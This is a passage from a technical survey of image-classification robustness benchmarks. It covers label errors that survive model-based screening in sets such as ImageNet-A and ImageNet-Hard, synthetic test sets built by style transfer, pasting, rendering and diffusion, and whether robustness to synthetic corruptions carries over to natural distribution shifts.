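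The filter also distorts the relation between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on the filtered set. When Taori and colleagues plotted the two for ImageNet-A, they found a bend at ResNet-50 and had to fit separate lines on either side of it. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images score close to chance on ImageNet-A, and accuracy climbs steeply for better ones. The climb is steep because the filter removed the images ResNet-50 could classify correctly, so even a modestly better network could score much higher, which is easy to mistake for a sudden gain in robustness.

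The best network in the original ImageNet-A results scored 28.2%, but the best of Guo's 103 models later scored 91.5% on a sample of 600 images. The set therefore no longer separates the strongest models well.

### ImageNet-O and the unknown classes that were known

Hendrycks and colleagues made ImageNet-O to test whether a model notices that an image belongs to none of its classes. They took images from the wider ImageNet collection, removed those in ImageNet-1k, and kept the ones that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to a known class. They then selected 2,000 clear images by hand.

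The test mixes these unknown images with ordinary validation images from 200 classes and checks whether low confidence identifies the unknown ones. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect detector. Random guessing gives 16.7%, because 2,000 of the 12,000 images are unknown. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, and the best network in the paper scored 24.8%.

However, some of the "unknown" images show known objects. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from ImageNet-O and found an object from ImageNet-1k in 20.2% of the clear cases. Sometimes the class lists overlap, as with "pickle" and "cucumber". In other images, a known object appears in the background or beside the main one.

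Such images can lower the better model's score. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a picture of a flying fox, an unknown class, with oranges in the background. A strong transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, which counted as an error. ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as correctly rejecting the image.

Overlapping classes and crowded pictures are enough to cause this contamination without the screen. Bitterwolf and colleagues found more of it, between 32% and 53%, in four other test sets drawn from the wider ImageNet collection by class name. The screen may add to it, since a model is more likely to be confident about a known class when that class is really in the picture, but the hand selection for ImageNet-O may have reduced it. Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and inspected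 every image themselves.

### Two relabellings of ImageNet

Researchers need images whose correct labels are known to measure how many mislabelled images a screen keeps. Two teams have relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, used six models to propose labels, and kept the original label without further checks where all the models agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, five raters judged whether each proposed label applied. A statistical method combined their answers, giving less weight to raters who seemed to make more errors. The resulting set, called ReaL, has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and leaves the remaining 3,163 unlabelled. Because raters saw only labels that the models or the original organisers had proposed, ReaL can miss an object that none of them named.

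Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the images from scratch in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators, helped by suggestions from models, drew boxes around the objects that stand out at first sight. They first tried to label every object, but gave this up because the result depended on how far each person zoomed in. According to the new labels, called ReImageNet, about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images show more than one class, and 3.8% show none of the 1,000 classes. The annotators were not experts on animal species, and they were still checking their work when the paper appeared.

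Guo uses ReImageNet as the main reference. He excludes the 2% of images with an unsure annotation and accepts an original label if any of the boxes contains that object. By this rule, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, compared with 15.7% when ReaL is the reference. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images.

### Wrong labels survive more often

Guo ran 103 public classifiers on the validation set and used them as filters, alone and in groups. Of these, 67 are networks trained on ImageNet labels, and he used 66 of them to study how filters behave. All 66 misclassify the same 1,892 images. Of the 1,833 images in this group that have a definite annotation, 61% have a wrong label.

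A simple formula shows how this happens. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole pool, f the share of images that survive the screen, and c the share of wrongly labelled images that survive. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is then

θ = π · c / f

The validation set has 48,912 images with a definite annotation, and 5,410 of them have a wrong label, so π = 11.06%. One ResNet-50 misclassifies 11,518 of the 48,912 images, so f = 23.55%. About 3,180 of the images it misclassifies have a wrong label, so c = 3,180 / 5,410 = 58.8%. The share of misclassified images with a wrong label is therefore θ = 11.06% × 58.8% / 23.55% = 27.6%. The table uses the same counts to compare this screen with the strictest one.

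| Screen | All images that survive (f) | Wrongly labelled images that survive (c) | Correctly labelled images that survive | Wrong labels among survivors (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 fails | 23.5% | 59% | 19% | 28% |
| All 66 networks fail | 3.7% | 21% | 1.6% | 61% |

Wrongly labelled images are about three times as likely as correctly labelled ones to pass the first screen, and about 13 times as likely to pass the second. Adding models removes images of both kinds, but a much larger share of the correctly labelled ones. Of the images that all 66 networks misclassify, 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects. Only 11% have a correct label and a single labelled object, which is the kind of image test set builders want.

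### Can the error rate be predicted?

Guo found that the error rate depends mainly on how few images survive. Each time their share halves, the share of wrong labels grows by a factor of about 1.3 if the screen adds models, and about 1.5 if it adds views of each image. He fitted curves to the 66 networks and tested them on screens built from other classifiers, where the average error was 2.4 percentage points. He also applied the rules of published test sets to ImageNet's validation images, and tried the strictest screen on ImageNetV2:

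| Rule | Images that survive | Wrong labels, measured | Wrong labels, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newer, diffusion-generated ImageNet-D (four models fail) | 10.8% | 41.4% | 41.5% |
| ImageNet-Hard (CLIP fails all 324 crops) | 3.3% | 53.6% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-A (ResNet-50 fails ten crops, 200 classes) | 2.3% | 24.1% | 60.4% |
| All 66 networks fail, on ImageNetV2 | 7.3% | 66.7% | 45.7% |

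The prediction for ImageNet-A is far too high because its filter could choose among only 200 classes. This limit prevents many mistakes, so fewer images are kept, but it removes correctly and wrongly labelled images at about the same rate. When Guo allowed all 1,000 classes, the prediction was within 4 points. The wrong prediction for ImageNetV2 is a bigger problem, because builders would need the curve for new pools of images.

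These figures describe the automatic screens alone. The finished test sets contain different images and went through checks by people.

### What is wrong in the finished sets

Guo could match 5,646 ImageNet-Hard images to their originals in the validation set. Of the 5,464 with a definite annotation, 32% have no correct label among the answers the benchmark accepts, more than twice the 14.7% that Taesiri and colleagues had estimated for the whole set. The earlier paper doesn't describe its inspection in detail, so the two figures may not cover the same faults. For the other sources, such as sketches and ObjectNet, one volunteer labelled a sample of 200 images and judged the benchmark's labels wrong in 41% of the 143 clear cases. Some of those labels may be correct, for objects that are hard to recognise, especially in ObjectNet, whose labels record what the photographer held or placed in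 front of the camera.

ImageNet-A has more accurate labels. The same volunteer found wrong labels in 10% of 140 clear cases (95% interval 5% to 16%). This is no higher than the 11.1% for ImageNet as a whole, and Guo concludes that wrong labels are not measurably more common in ImageNet-A. The comparison is rough because the error rate for the same 200 classes in ImageNet is 6.5%, the volunteer could not decide on another 60 images, and nobody has measured the error rate of the web photographs from which ImageNet-A came. Hand selection is probably a large part of why the error rate is not higher, since 24% of the images that passed the automatic rule alone had wrong labels in Guo's test.

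Volkov and colleagues reached a compatible figure without new human labels. They took the ImageNet-A images on which two strong models gave the same answer and counted how often that answer contradicted the label. After subtracting the rate at which the pair had been wrong on ImageNet, they estimated at least 433 label errors among 7,500 images, or 5.8%. This assumes that the two models are no more likely to share a mistake on ImageNet-A than on ordinary images, which is doubtful because the photographs were chosen to mislead models, so the true number may be lower.

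### Corrected scores and better screens

Correcting the labels changes the ranking of models only slightly. On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, Guo first added ReImageNet's classes to the accepted answers, and the best model rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. This still counts a match with a wrong original label as correct. When he accepted only classes that are in the image, and dropped images that contain none, the same model went from 64.3% to 65.3%. The rank correlation between old and new scores (Kendall's tau) was 0.93, and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places.

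Conclusions about robustness are more sensitive to label errors. With the original labels, 22 image-and-text models such as CLIP had an average effective robustness of −3.7 points on ImageNet-Hard, meaning they did worse than their ImageNet accuracy predicts. With corrected labels, the average was +2.1. However, half of those corrections are based on the outputs of two AI models. On the half that people relabelled, the average rose from −12.5 to −8.4 but stayed negative.

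Guo recommends that builders test a new screen on a relabelled image set before release and publish what share of the images it keeps are wrongly labelled. Guo also recommends that developers report accuracy on corrected labels alongside the original score, and that maintainers of existing sets publish corrected labels. Volkov and colleagues argue against building a benchmark in a single pass. In their experience, annotators discover many of the problems only while labelling, so the labels and instructions need repeated revision.

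Guo also tried screening first and verifying afterwards. He took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 networks get wrong, and kept those that both relabellings confirm show only the labelled class. The 36 classifiers not used for screening averaged 22% accuracy before this check and 44% after it, so the verified images are still hard. But only 444 remain, fewer than one for every two ImageNet classes, and the check removes every picture with several labelled objects, which are common in ordinary photographs.

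## Edited, rendered and generated images

Screening for images that models get wrong finds hard pictures but doesn't show why they are hard. To find a cause, researchers can make their own test images and change one thing at a time. ImageNet-C does this for image quality. Other synthetic sets change what a picture shows, such as an object's surface, size or background, or the weather. They are made with style transfer, cutting and pasting, rendering from 3D models, or diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which turn random noise into a picture.

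Editing can change an image's background without changing the object. ObjectNet's workers photographed teapots in kitchens and bedrooms, but usually different teapots under different lamps. If a program pastes the same cut-out teapot into both rooms, a difference in accuracy must come from the room or from the pasting. Much of the work of building these test sets goes into separating those two causes.

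### Style transfer: shape against texture

Style transfer repaints a picture with the colours and brushwork of another while keeping its large shapes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used it to test whether networks recognise a cat by its outline or by the texture of its fur. They repainted each ImageNet image once, in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. The resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, is as large as ImageNet and keeps its labels, but texture no longer indicates the class.

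A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has the right class among its top five predictions for 92.9% of ordinary validation images but only 16.4% of stylised ones. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images reaches 79.0% on stylised validation images, so these images still contain enough information for classification. It also reaches 82.6% on ordinary photographs.

A low score on Stylized-ImageNet could simply mean that the pictures look unfamiliar. Geirhos and colleagues therefore built a smaller set that measures the preference directly. They took 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, such as elephant skin, all of which four standard networks classified correctly. By combining them they made 1,280 images in 16 classes, including a cat with the skin of an elephant. If a model names the shape's class n_s times and the texture's class n_t times, its *shape bias* is

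n_s / (n_s + n_t)

The shape bias was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet and 22.1% for ResNet-50. Training ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet raised it to 81%.

The shape bias formula ignores every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture class, so it does not measure accuracy. A model that named the shape in 8 of 100 images, the texture in 2 and something else in the other 90 would have a shape bias of 80%. This matters for the conflict images, many of which seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise, according to Geirhos and colleagues.

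The preference is also easy to reverse. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020), a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet and then on ordinary ImageNet classified images by texture 79.7% of the time. The bias depends at least as much on the most recent training images as on the network's design.

### Cutting and pasting

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues used cut-outs to measure how much classifiers depend on backgrounds. Their test set, the Backgrounds Challenge, groups ImageNet images into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle. Each version has 450 images per class, or 4,050 in all.

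The GrabCut algorithm outlines the object inside a box drawn by ImageNet's annotators, and a program pastes the object onto a background from another picture. To make a background without an object, the program covers the box with copies of a strip from the rest of the image. Xiao and colleagues decided against using a neural network to fill the box, since it might have learned that a gap on a flower usually contains an insect. They also checked the test images by hand and removed cut-outs that missed the object or kept much of the old background.

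These are the scores of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, where guessing would give 11.1%:

| Version | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The image's own | 96.2% |
| Mixed-Same | From another image of the same class | 82.3% |
| Mixed-Rand | From an image of a random class | 76.3% |
| Only-BG-T | The image's own, with the object covered | 17.8% |

Accuracy is 20 points lower on Mixed-Rand than on the original images, but only 6 of those points measure the effect of a misleading background. The other 14 are already lost on Mixed-Same, where the new background still fits the class. Rough edges and other side effects of the editing probably explain much of that loss. Xiao and colleagues call the difference between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand the *background gap*. It was between 6 and 14 points for the five ImageNet-trained networks they tested. Some backgrounds are much more misleading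 than the average. For 87.5% of the objects, they could find one that made a network predict the background's class.

SI-Score applies the same technique to size, position and rotation. Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *SI-Score*, describe 614 cut-out objects from 62 classes, pasted onto 867 backgrounds without prominent objects of their own. The set has 611,608 images in three parts:

- **Size:** 92,884 images in which a centred object covers from 1% to 100% of the picture.
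- **Location:** 479,184 images in which the object's centre moves over a grid of 21 × 21 points.
- **Rotation:** 39,540 images in which a centred object turns in steps of 20 degrees.

Vision transformers kept more of their accuracy than ResNets with similar ImageNet scores when the object was near the edge of the picture. CLIP was less sensitive to location than a ResNet-50 that scored more than ten points higher on ImageNet. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), which introduced the set, found that models pre-trained on more data were less sensitive to location, size and rotation.

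The location images also vary in how much of the object is visible. When an object's centre lies on a corner of the picture, up to three quarters of the object is cut off, so a drop in accuracy near the edge reflects both position and missing parts. Comparing models with each other is safer, and Yung and colleagues recommend it. SI-Score is still in use, and *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) includes it among five standard out-of-distribution tests.

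### Rendering from 3D models

A 3D model can be viewed from any angle, whereas a cut-out shows only one side of an object. *Photorealistic Unreal Graphics* (*PUG*, 2023) builds its scenes in Unreal Engine, software best known for its use in video games. *PUG* combines imported 3D objects and backgrounds into an adjustable scene and packages it as a program. Researchers can then request images with a few lines of Python and a settings file. The published datasets consist of still images rendered in advance.

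A researcher could test pose by rendering one chair against one wall from the front, from behind and from below, changing only the viewpoint. The images have no pasted edges, and the label is known because the researcher chose the 3D model. The main drawback is limited coverage. *CNS-Bench* points out that every class needs its own 3D models, and that ordinary rendering handles weather such as snow badly.

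### ImageNet-D and its four-model screen

Diffusion models need only a sentence. For ImageNet-D, Zhang and colleagues combined their 113 classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials in prompts such as "A backpack made of leather". They kept a picture if three CLIP models and a ResNet-50 all got it wrong. Adding models to the screen made the surviving pictures harder for other models too, but the effect slowed after four. Of the 4,835 final images, 3,764 vary the background, 498 the texture and 573 the material. (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, test on the older set of the same name.)

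ResNet-101 scored 12.6% on ImageNet-D and 67.7% on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues also applied their screen to ImageNet to see whether generated pictures expose failures as well as photographs do. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 are chatbots that accept images.

| Model | All of ImageNet | ImageNet images that pass the screen | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
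| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

Screened photographs are harder to classify than screened generated pictures. Wrong labels probably explain part of the difference, since they often survive this screen, as Guo found, whereas people checked ImageNet-D afterwards. Even so, the table is not evidence that unusual backgrounds or materials in particular caused ImageNet-D's low scores. The chatbots' scores need to be read separately because the chatbots chose between only two answers, the correct class and CLIP's most confident wrong answer. Guessing would therefore score 50%, and LLaVA did no better than that.

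ImageNet-D also lacks some of the control that makes synthetic images attractive. Changing the background in a prompt for a backpack usually changes the backpack and its position too.

### Shifts by degrees

Two newer sets restore that control and let researchers vary a factor gradually. *CNS-Bench*, from 2025, trains a small add-on to Stable Diffusion for each of 100 ImageNet classes and each of 14 shifts, eight of them styles and six kinds of weather. If θ stands for the generator's parameters and Δ for the add-on, the picture comes from a generator with parameters

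θ + s · Δ

where s sets the strength, from 0 (no shift) to 2.5. The add-on stays off for the first quarter of the generation steps, which largely fix the layout, so the same dog keeps its place while the snow around it gets heavier. There are 32,028 images at each of six strengths, or 192,168 in all.

ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 91% at strength 0 to 72% at strength 2.5. The ranking of models can also change with strength. A standard vision transformer does better than the other models under a light painting style and worse under a heavy one. Failures accumulate slowly under snow, but many appear at a strength of about 1.5 in the cartoon style, possibly because models start to classify the images as "comic book".

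In November 2026, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, introduced ImageNet-OOC1k, which grades how badly an object and its background fit together. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet validation images and pasted in cut-outs from 918 classes. To measure the mismatch, they used the last layer of a classifier, which holds a list of numbers, u, for each class. The distance between classes i and j is

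d(i, j) = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (|u_i| |u_j|)

averaged over ten networks after rescaling. For a background that once contained a hen, other birds are close. Across 953,862 composites and 35 models, accuracy fell by 14.5 points on average between the 25 nearest classes and the 25 farthest, and by roughly 9 to 19 points for individual models.

"Distance" here means how far apart classifiers place the classes. The decline also appeared with distances from three independently pre-trained networks, but WordNet distances gave a different curve, so the result does not hold for every measure of semantic distance. Accuracy rose with distance for some backgrounds, more often human-made settings than natural ones.

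### Artefacts and impossible scenes

ImageNet-OOC1k is made by pasting objects onto backgrounds, so the pasting itself could cause its decline. Bersch and colleagues measured 18 properties of the composites, including the size, position and outline of the object, and found almost no correlation with distance (at most 0.027). When they allowed for placement, size and the average difficulty of each background and cut-out, the decline shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points but remained clear in every model. In a separate sample of 30,000 composites, how visible the pasted edge was made almost no difference. These checks are more thorough than a single control such as Mixed-Same, but they cannot separate a mismatch in meaning between a particular object and a particular scene from a mismatch in, say, their lighting.

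Bersch and colleagues filled the holes in the backgrounds with a neural network, the method that Xiao and colleagues had avoided, and repeated the filling until a person accepted the result. Six representative models still classified an average of 13.3% of these backgrounds as the removed object. Legitimate context, such as water behind a missing duck, probably explains much of this, but faint traces of the object or content generated by the filling network could contribute.

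Even a flawless composite may show something that never happens. ImageNet-D has a bench in a swimming pool, and SI-Score turns objects upside down. Odd pairings of object and background are useful for testing whether a model relies on the background, but a model's average score on such scenes is a poor predictor of its errors in real use, because it gives a bench in a pool as much weight as a bench in a park.

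### Is the object really in the picture?

A generated picture gets its label from its prompt, which the generator may not have followed. For ImageNet-D, graduate students first removed pictures that were invalid, unclear or showed more than one class. Then, for each image in a sample, ten Mechanical Turk workers said whether they could recognise the named object and whether the object shown could be used as one. The second question allows for objects made of strange materials, but it also makes the class wider than the one ImageNet models learned.

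Each task of up to 20 images included hidden tests. One picture clearly showed the object, one clearly did not, and two appeared twice to check for consistency. Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who failed any test. The 679 remaining workers completed 1,540 tasks, with 91.09% agreement. Like ImageNet's original annotators, they only confirmed or rejected a proposed label.

*CNS-Bench* has too many pictures to check by hand, so it uses an automatic filter to remove those that no longer show their class. Two of the filter's four tests use CLIP to compare a picture with text naming its class. The other two compare the picture with its unshifted version, one using CLIP and the other DINOv2, a network trained on images alone. The filter deletes a picture that fails two tests. On hand-labelled pictures, it caught 88% of those that had lost their class and wrongly deleted 12%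 of the good ones. A filter based only on CLIP and text caught 90% but wrongly deleted 36% of the good ones, many of which were just hard to classify. In a user study of the finished set, about 1% of the pictures did not show their class.

The choice of filter can still favour some models. *CNS-Bench* excluded ImageNet-trained networks from its filter to avoid such a bias, but three of the filter's four tests rely on CLIP, so it tends to delete pictures that CLIP cannot recognise. This may partly explain why one large CLIP model lost only 5 points between the weakest and strongest shift, while ResNet-50 lost 18 to 19. In ImageNet-D, the filter works against CLIP instead.

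### A generator that learned from the same web

Stable Diffusion and CLIP were both trained on pictures and captions from the web, so the generator may produce typical versions of objects, which CLIP also recognises best. This would explain why CLIP did better on Zhang and colleagues' unscreened pictures than on ImageNet. The generator's learned associations can also lower accuracy. If it associates snow with certain breeds of dog, a "snow" shift changes the dog as well. For this reason, *CNS-Bench* acknowledges that classifiers' failures on its images cannot always be attributed to the intended factor. Adding DINOv2 to the filter reduces the reliance on CLIP, but it doesn't change what the generator produces. A direct test would retrain the model being tested without the web images used to train the generator, much as Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed renditions from CLIP's training data.

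Generated pictures look different from ImageNet photographs even before any shift is applied, which is a problem for models trained only on ImageNet. ResNet-50 recognised 68% of plain Stable Diffusion pictures of 100 classes. *CNS-Bench* raised this to 74% by using ImageNet photographs to teach the generator a new "word" for each class.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 further on about 111,000 generated pictures that the screening models had classified correctly, and its ImageNet-D accuracy rose from 8.6% to 27.9%. Training on the same number of extra ImageNet photographs raised it only to 10.4%. On ObjectNet's real photographs, the network trained on generated pictures did only slightly better than the one trained on extra photographs (26.1% against 24.8%). Most of the gain on ImageNet-D therefore probably came from familiarity with how Stable Diffusion's pictures look.

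## Whether robustness to synthetic shifts carries over to natural ones

Altering existing images by computer is much cheaper than collecting and labelling new photographs. If models that handle computed noise and blur well also handle unfamiliar photographs well, synthetic test sets can stand in for natural ones. Taori and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They list 78 standard models trained only on ImageNet, 86 that use some technique meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data. (These add up to 194, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

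### Accuracy above the line

Models that do better on ordinary images usually do better on shifted ones too, so a high score on a shifted set may only reflect general accuracy. For example, if one model falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another falls from 90% to 76%, the second loses 14 points rather than 5 but is still slightly more accurate on the shifted images.

Taori and colleagues separate the two effects by predicting each model's shifted accuracy from its ordinary accuracy. They plot both accuracies for the standard models and fit a straight line. Before fitting, they convert each accuracy p with the logit function:

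logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A rise from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, then counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. If x is a model's ordinary accuracy, its predicted accuracy on the shifted set, β(x), satisfies

logit( β(x) ) = a · logit(x) + b

where a and b come from the fit. The model's effective robustness is

ρ = (accuracy on the shifted set) − β(x)

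A model on the line has ρ = 0, whatever its accuracy. The line fits the standard models closely, with r² = 1.00 (rounded) for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet.

A technique can also raise ρ by making a model worse on ordinary images, which lowers the model's predicted accuracy under shift. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy when a technique is added to a given model. On a test of neighbouring video frames, for example, networks trained on adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50.

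### Two models with the same ImageNet accuracy

Two of the 204 models score 82.69% on ImageNet. One is a ResNeXt-101 first trained on about a billion Instagram images. The other is an EfficientNet-B4 trained with AdvProp, a method that adds adversarial examples to the training images.

The scores of AlexNet and ResNet-152 imply that a is roughly 0.90 and b roughly −0.47 for ImageNetV2. An ImageNet accuracy of 0.8269 has a logit of 1.56, and 0.90 × 1.56 − 0.47 = 0.93, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 72% on ImageNetV2. The prediction is the same for both models with this ImageNet accuracy because it depends on nothing else.

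| Model | Predicted on ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 | Average accuracy on corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram | About 72% | +1.59 points | 60.81% |
| EfficientNet-B4, AdvProp | About 72% | +0.42 points | 64.88% |

EfficientNet-B4 is 4 points better than ResNeXt-101 on corrupted images, but ResNeXt-101 is more than a point better on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. A researcher choosing between them by corruption scores alone would have picked the worse model for ImageNetV2.

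### What the 204 models showed

Across the whole collection, the non-standard models also showed little link between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of only 0.24, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. For ObjectNet the correlation was −0.01. Robustness to adversarial examples had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Robustness to corruptions correlated more strongly with effective robustness on two sets of single video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52.

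No single corruption predicted all the natural shifts, though some did better than the average of all corruptions. Effective robustness on the released brightness images had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, compared with 0.08 for Gaussian noise. But training on a corruption that was a better predictor did not necessarily help much. A ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.28 on ImageNetV2, compared with −0.36 for the same network trained without them.

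More training data was the main exception, but its effect was small and uneven. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 reached 2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, and about 1.5 for several networks trained on Instagram images. It was −0.23 for a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from Google's internal JFT collection. Taori and colleagues suggested that differences in the variety or quality of the labels might explain such cases. They also trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, and on 125, 250 or 500 of its classes, which changed accuracy but not effective robustness. These experiments only made ImageNet smaller, so they could not show what happens with far larger sets.

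The low correlation for ImageNetV2 also needs some caution. Nearly all the models have between −1.4 and +2.1 points of effective robustness on that set, and a score based on 10,000 images has a standard error of almost half a point. Random error weakens any correlation when the real differences are this small. Taori and colleagues also chose their natural shifts from those already popular in research, and they did not test changes in demographic groups. Their result is good evidence that an average over many corruptions is a poor substitute for testing on these particular photographs, but it does not show that synthetic tests never predict natural robustness.

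### Real blur, shop fronts and clothing

Hendrycks and colleagues disputed the broader claim and built test sets to check it. One of them, Real Blurry Images, contains 1,000 naturally blurry Flickr photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, for comparison with the synthetic blur in ImageNet-C. Larger networks, self-attention (layers that relate distant parts of an image), pretraining on more data and varied data augmentation all helped on both ImageNet-C and the real blur. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix gave the lowest error.

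Three of these four approaches are weak evidence of transfer, because they also made the networks more accurate on ordinary images. The augmentation result is stronger evidence, because a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix is no more accurate on ordinary images than a standard one, so general accuracy cannot explain its advantage on blurred photographs. Its error on ImageNet-R was also lower, at 53.2% compared with 63.9% for the standard network. Neither augmentation method copies the ImageNet-C corruptions or was designed to imitate the cartoons and embroidery in ImageNet-R.

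Augmentation helped much less with shifts that don't change texture or sharpness. StreetView StoreFronts contains images of shop fronts cropped from Google Street View and sorted into 20 types of business. The 200,000 training images were taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new camera system. Four test sets have 10,000 images each, and each set differs from the training images only in the year, the camera or the country. The table gives the share of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

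| Training | No shift | Old camera | 2017 | 2018 | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2% | 28.6% | 27.7% | 28.3% | 56.7% |
| With AugMix | 26.6% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 27.7% | 55.4% |
| With DeepAugment | 30.5% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 31.3% | 59.1% |

On Street View photos of shop fronts, a different camera or year hardly changed the error rate, but errors roughly doubled in France, where shop fronts and architecture look different. No augmentation method closed that gap. Hendrycks and colleagues could not test the other approaches on these images because they could keep each copy of the data for only 30 days.

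DeepFashion Remixed applies the same design to photographs of clothing. Its 48,000 training images show medium-sized, partly hidden items without zoom, and each of eight test sets changes one attribute, such as size or how much of the item is hidden. Since a picture can show several items, the score is mean average precision, which measures how well the model ranks pictures that contain an item above those that don't. A ResNet-50 scored 77.6 without a shift and 55.1 on average with one. AugMix raised these scores to 80.4 and 57.3, so the gap stayed about the same. Pretraining and larger networks did no better at closing it.

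### Choosing corruptions that predict natural shifts

ImageNet-C may also be a poor predictor because of the corruptions it contains. Nearly half are noise or blur, so its average gives a lot of weight to damaged fine detail. Laugros and colleagues looked for a better selection among 40 corruptions, including rotations and colour changes.

Laugros and colleagues trained one network on each of 40 corruptions and measured how much that training helped against each of the others. Two corruptions *overlap* if training on either helps with both. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the corruptions into six categories, including blurs, lighting changes, colour distortions and movements of the image. They made 1,000 random selections, each with the same number of corruptions from every category, and compared them with five natural test sets on 21 models. The table gives the average correlation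 between the models' accuracy losses on the synthetic and natural images.

| Natural set | ImageNet-C | Three corruptions from each of six categories |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.642 | 0.729 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.565 | 0.707 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.641 | 0.725 |
| ObjectNet | 0.807 | 0.796 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.857 | 0.785 |
| Average | 0.702 | 0.748 |

Selections of corruptions that covered more categories, balanced them and included more corruptions predicted natural robustness better on average. The gain was modest, and ImageNet-C was still the better predictor for ImageNetV2. Laugros and colleagues could not explain the ImageNetV2 result.

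These correlations look much higher than those Taori and colleagues found, but the two papers measure different things. Laugros and colleagues use the plain drop from ordinary to shifted accuracy, without adjusting for what ordinary accuracy predicts. They say their models have comparable ordinary accuracy, but the models range from a ResNet-18 to a ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram images, which score 69.8% and 84.2% on ImageNet in Taori and colleagues' tests. Better classifiers tend to lose less accuracy under both synthetic and natural shifts, and that alone produces a correlation. The comparison between selections is still useful because all were tested on the same models, but a correlation of 0.75 does not mean that a technique that helps on corruptions will help on photographs.

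### When robustness carries over

Most of these results are consistent with robustness transferring between shifts that change similar things in an image. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix is the clearest case, because Taori and colleagues later added it to their collection. Its effective robustness was 14.2 points on corruptions, 10.2 on ImageNet-R and −0.1 on ImageNetV2, and it gained nothing on ObjectNet either. Corruptions and renditions both disturb texture and fine detail, whereas the photographs in ImageNetV2 have ordinary textures and ObjectNet is hard for other reasons, such as odd viewpoints.

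The two papers' results on ImageNet-R therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.35 between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-R across all non-standard models, but 0.76 among models with robustness techniques other than adversarial training. Adversarial training fits the explanation less well. It trains a network to ignore tiny changes in pixels, so its effective robustness on neighbouring video frames, which differ by small amounts, is expected. But one adversarially trained network reached 22.7 points on ImageNet-R, whose images differ from photographs in much more than tiny details.

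However, it is easy to call shifts similar once the results are known, and neither side measured similarity in advance. Eric Mintun and co-authors measured the distance between augmentations and corruptions in a network's feature space. Measuring the distance between synthetic and natural test sets in the same way would make the explanation testable.

Two papers on street scenes show why appearance alone is an unreliable guide to whether robustness carries over. Both study segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, and compare computed corruptions with ACDC, a set of real driving photographs taken in bad weather and at night. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation between average performance on the two. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) found the same for the average, but results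 varied for single corruptions. Performance on computed snow correlated strongly with performance on ACDC, while performance on computed fog and brightness correlated only weakly, although ACDC contains real fog and changes of light. The comparison seems to use ACDC as a whole, so computed fog might still predict performance in real fog.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* goes too far in concluding that researchers no longer need to photograph such conditions. The correlation concerns raw performance, so it has the same weakness as the one in Laugros and colleagues' study. A developer also cannot infer from a correct ranking of models how often any of them will fail in real snow.

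### CLIP's effective robustness

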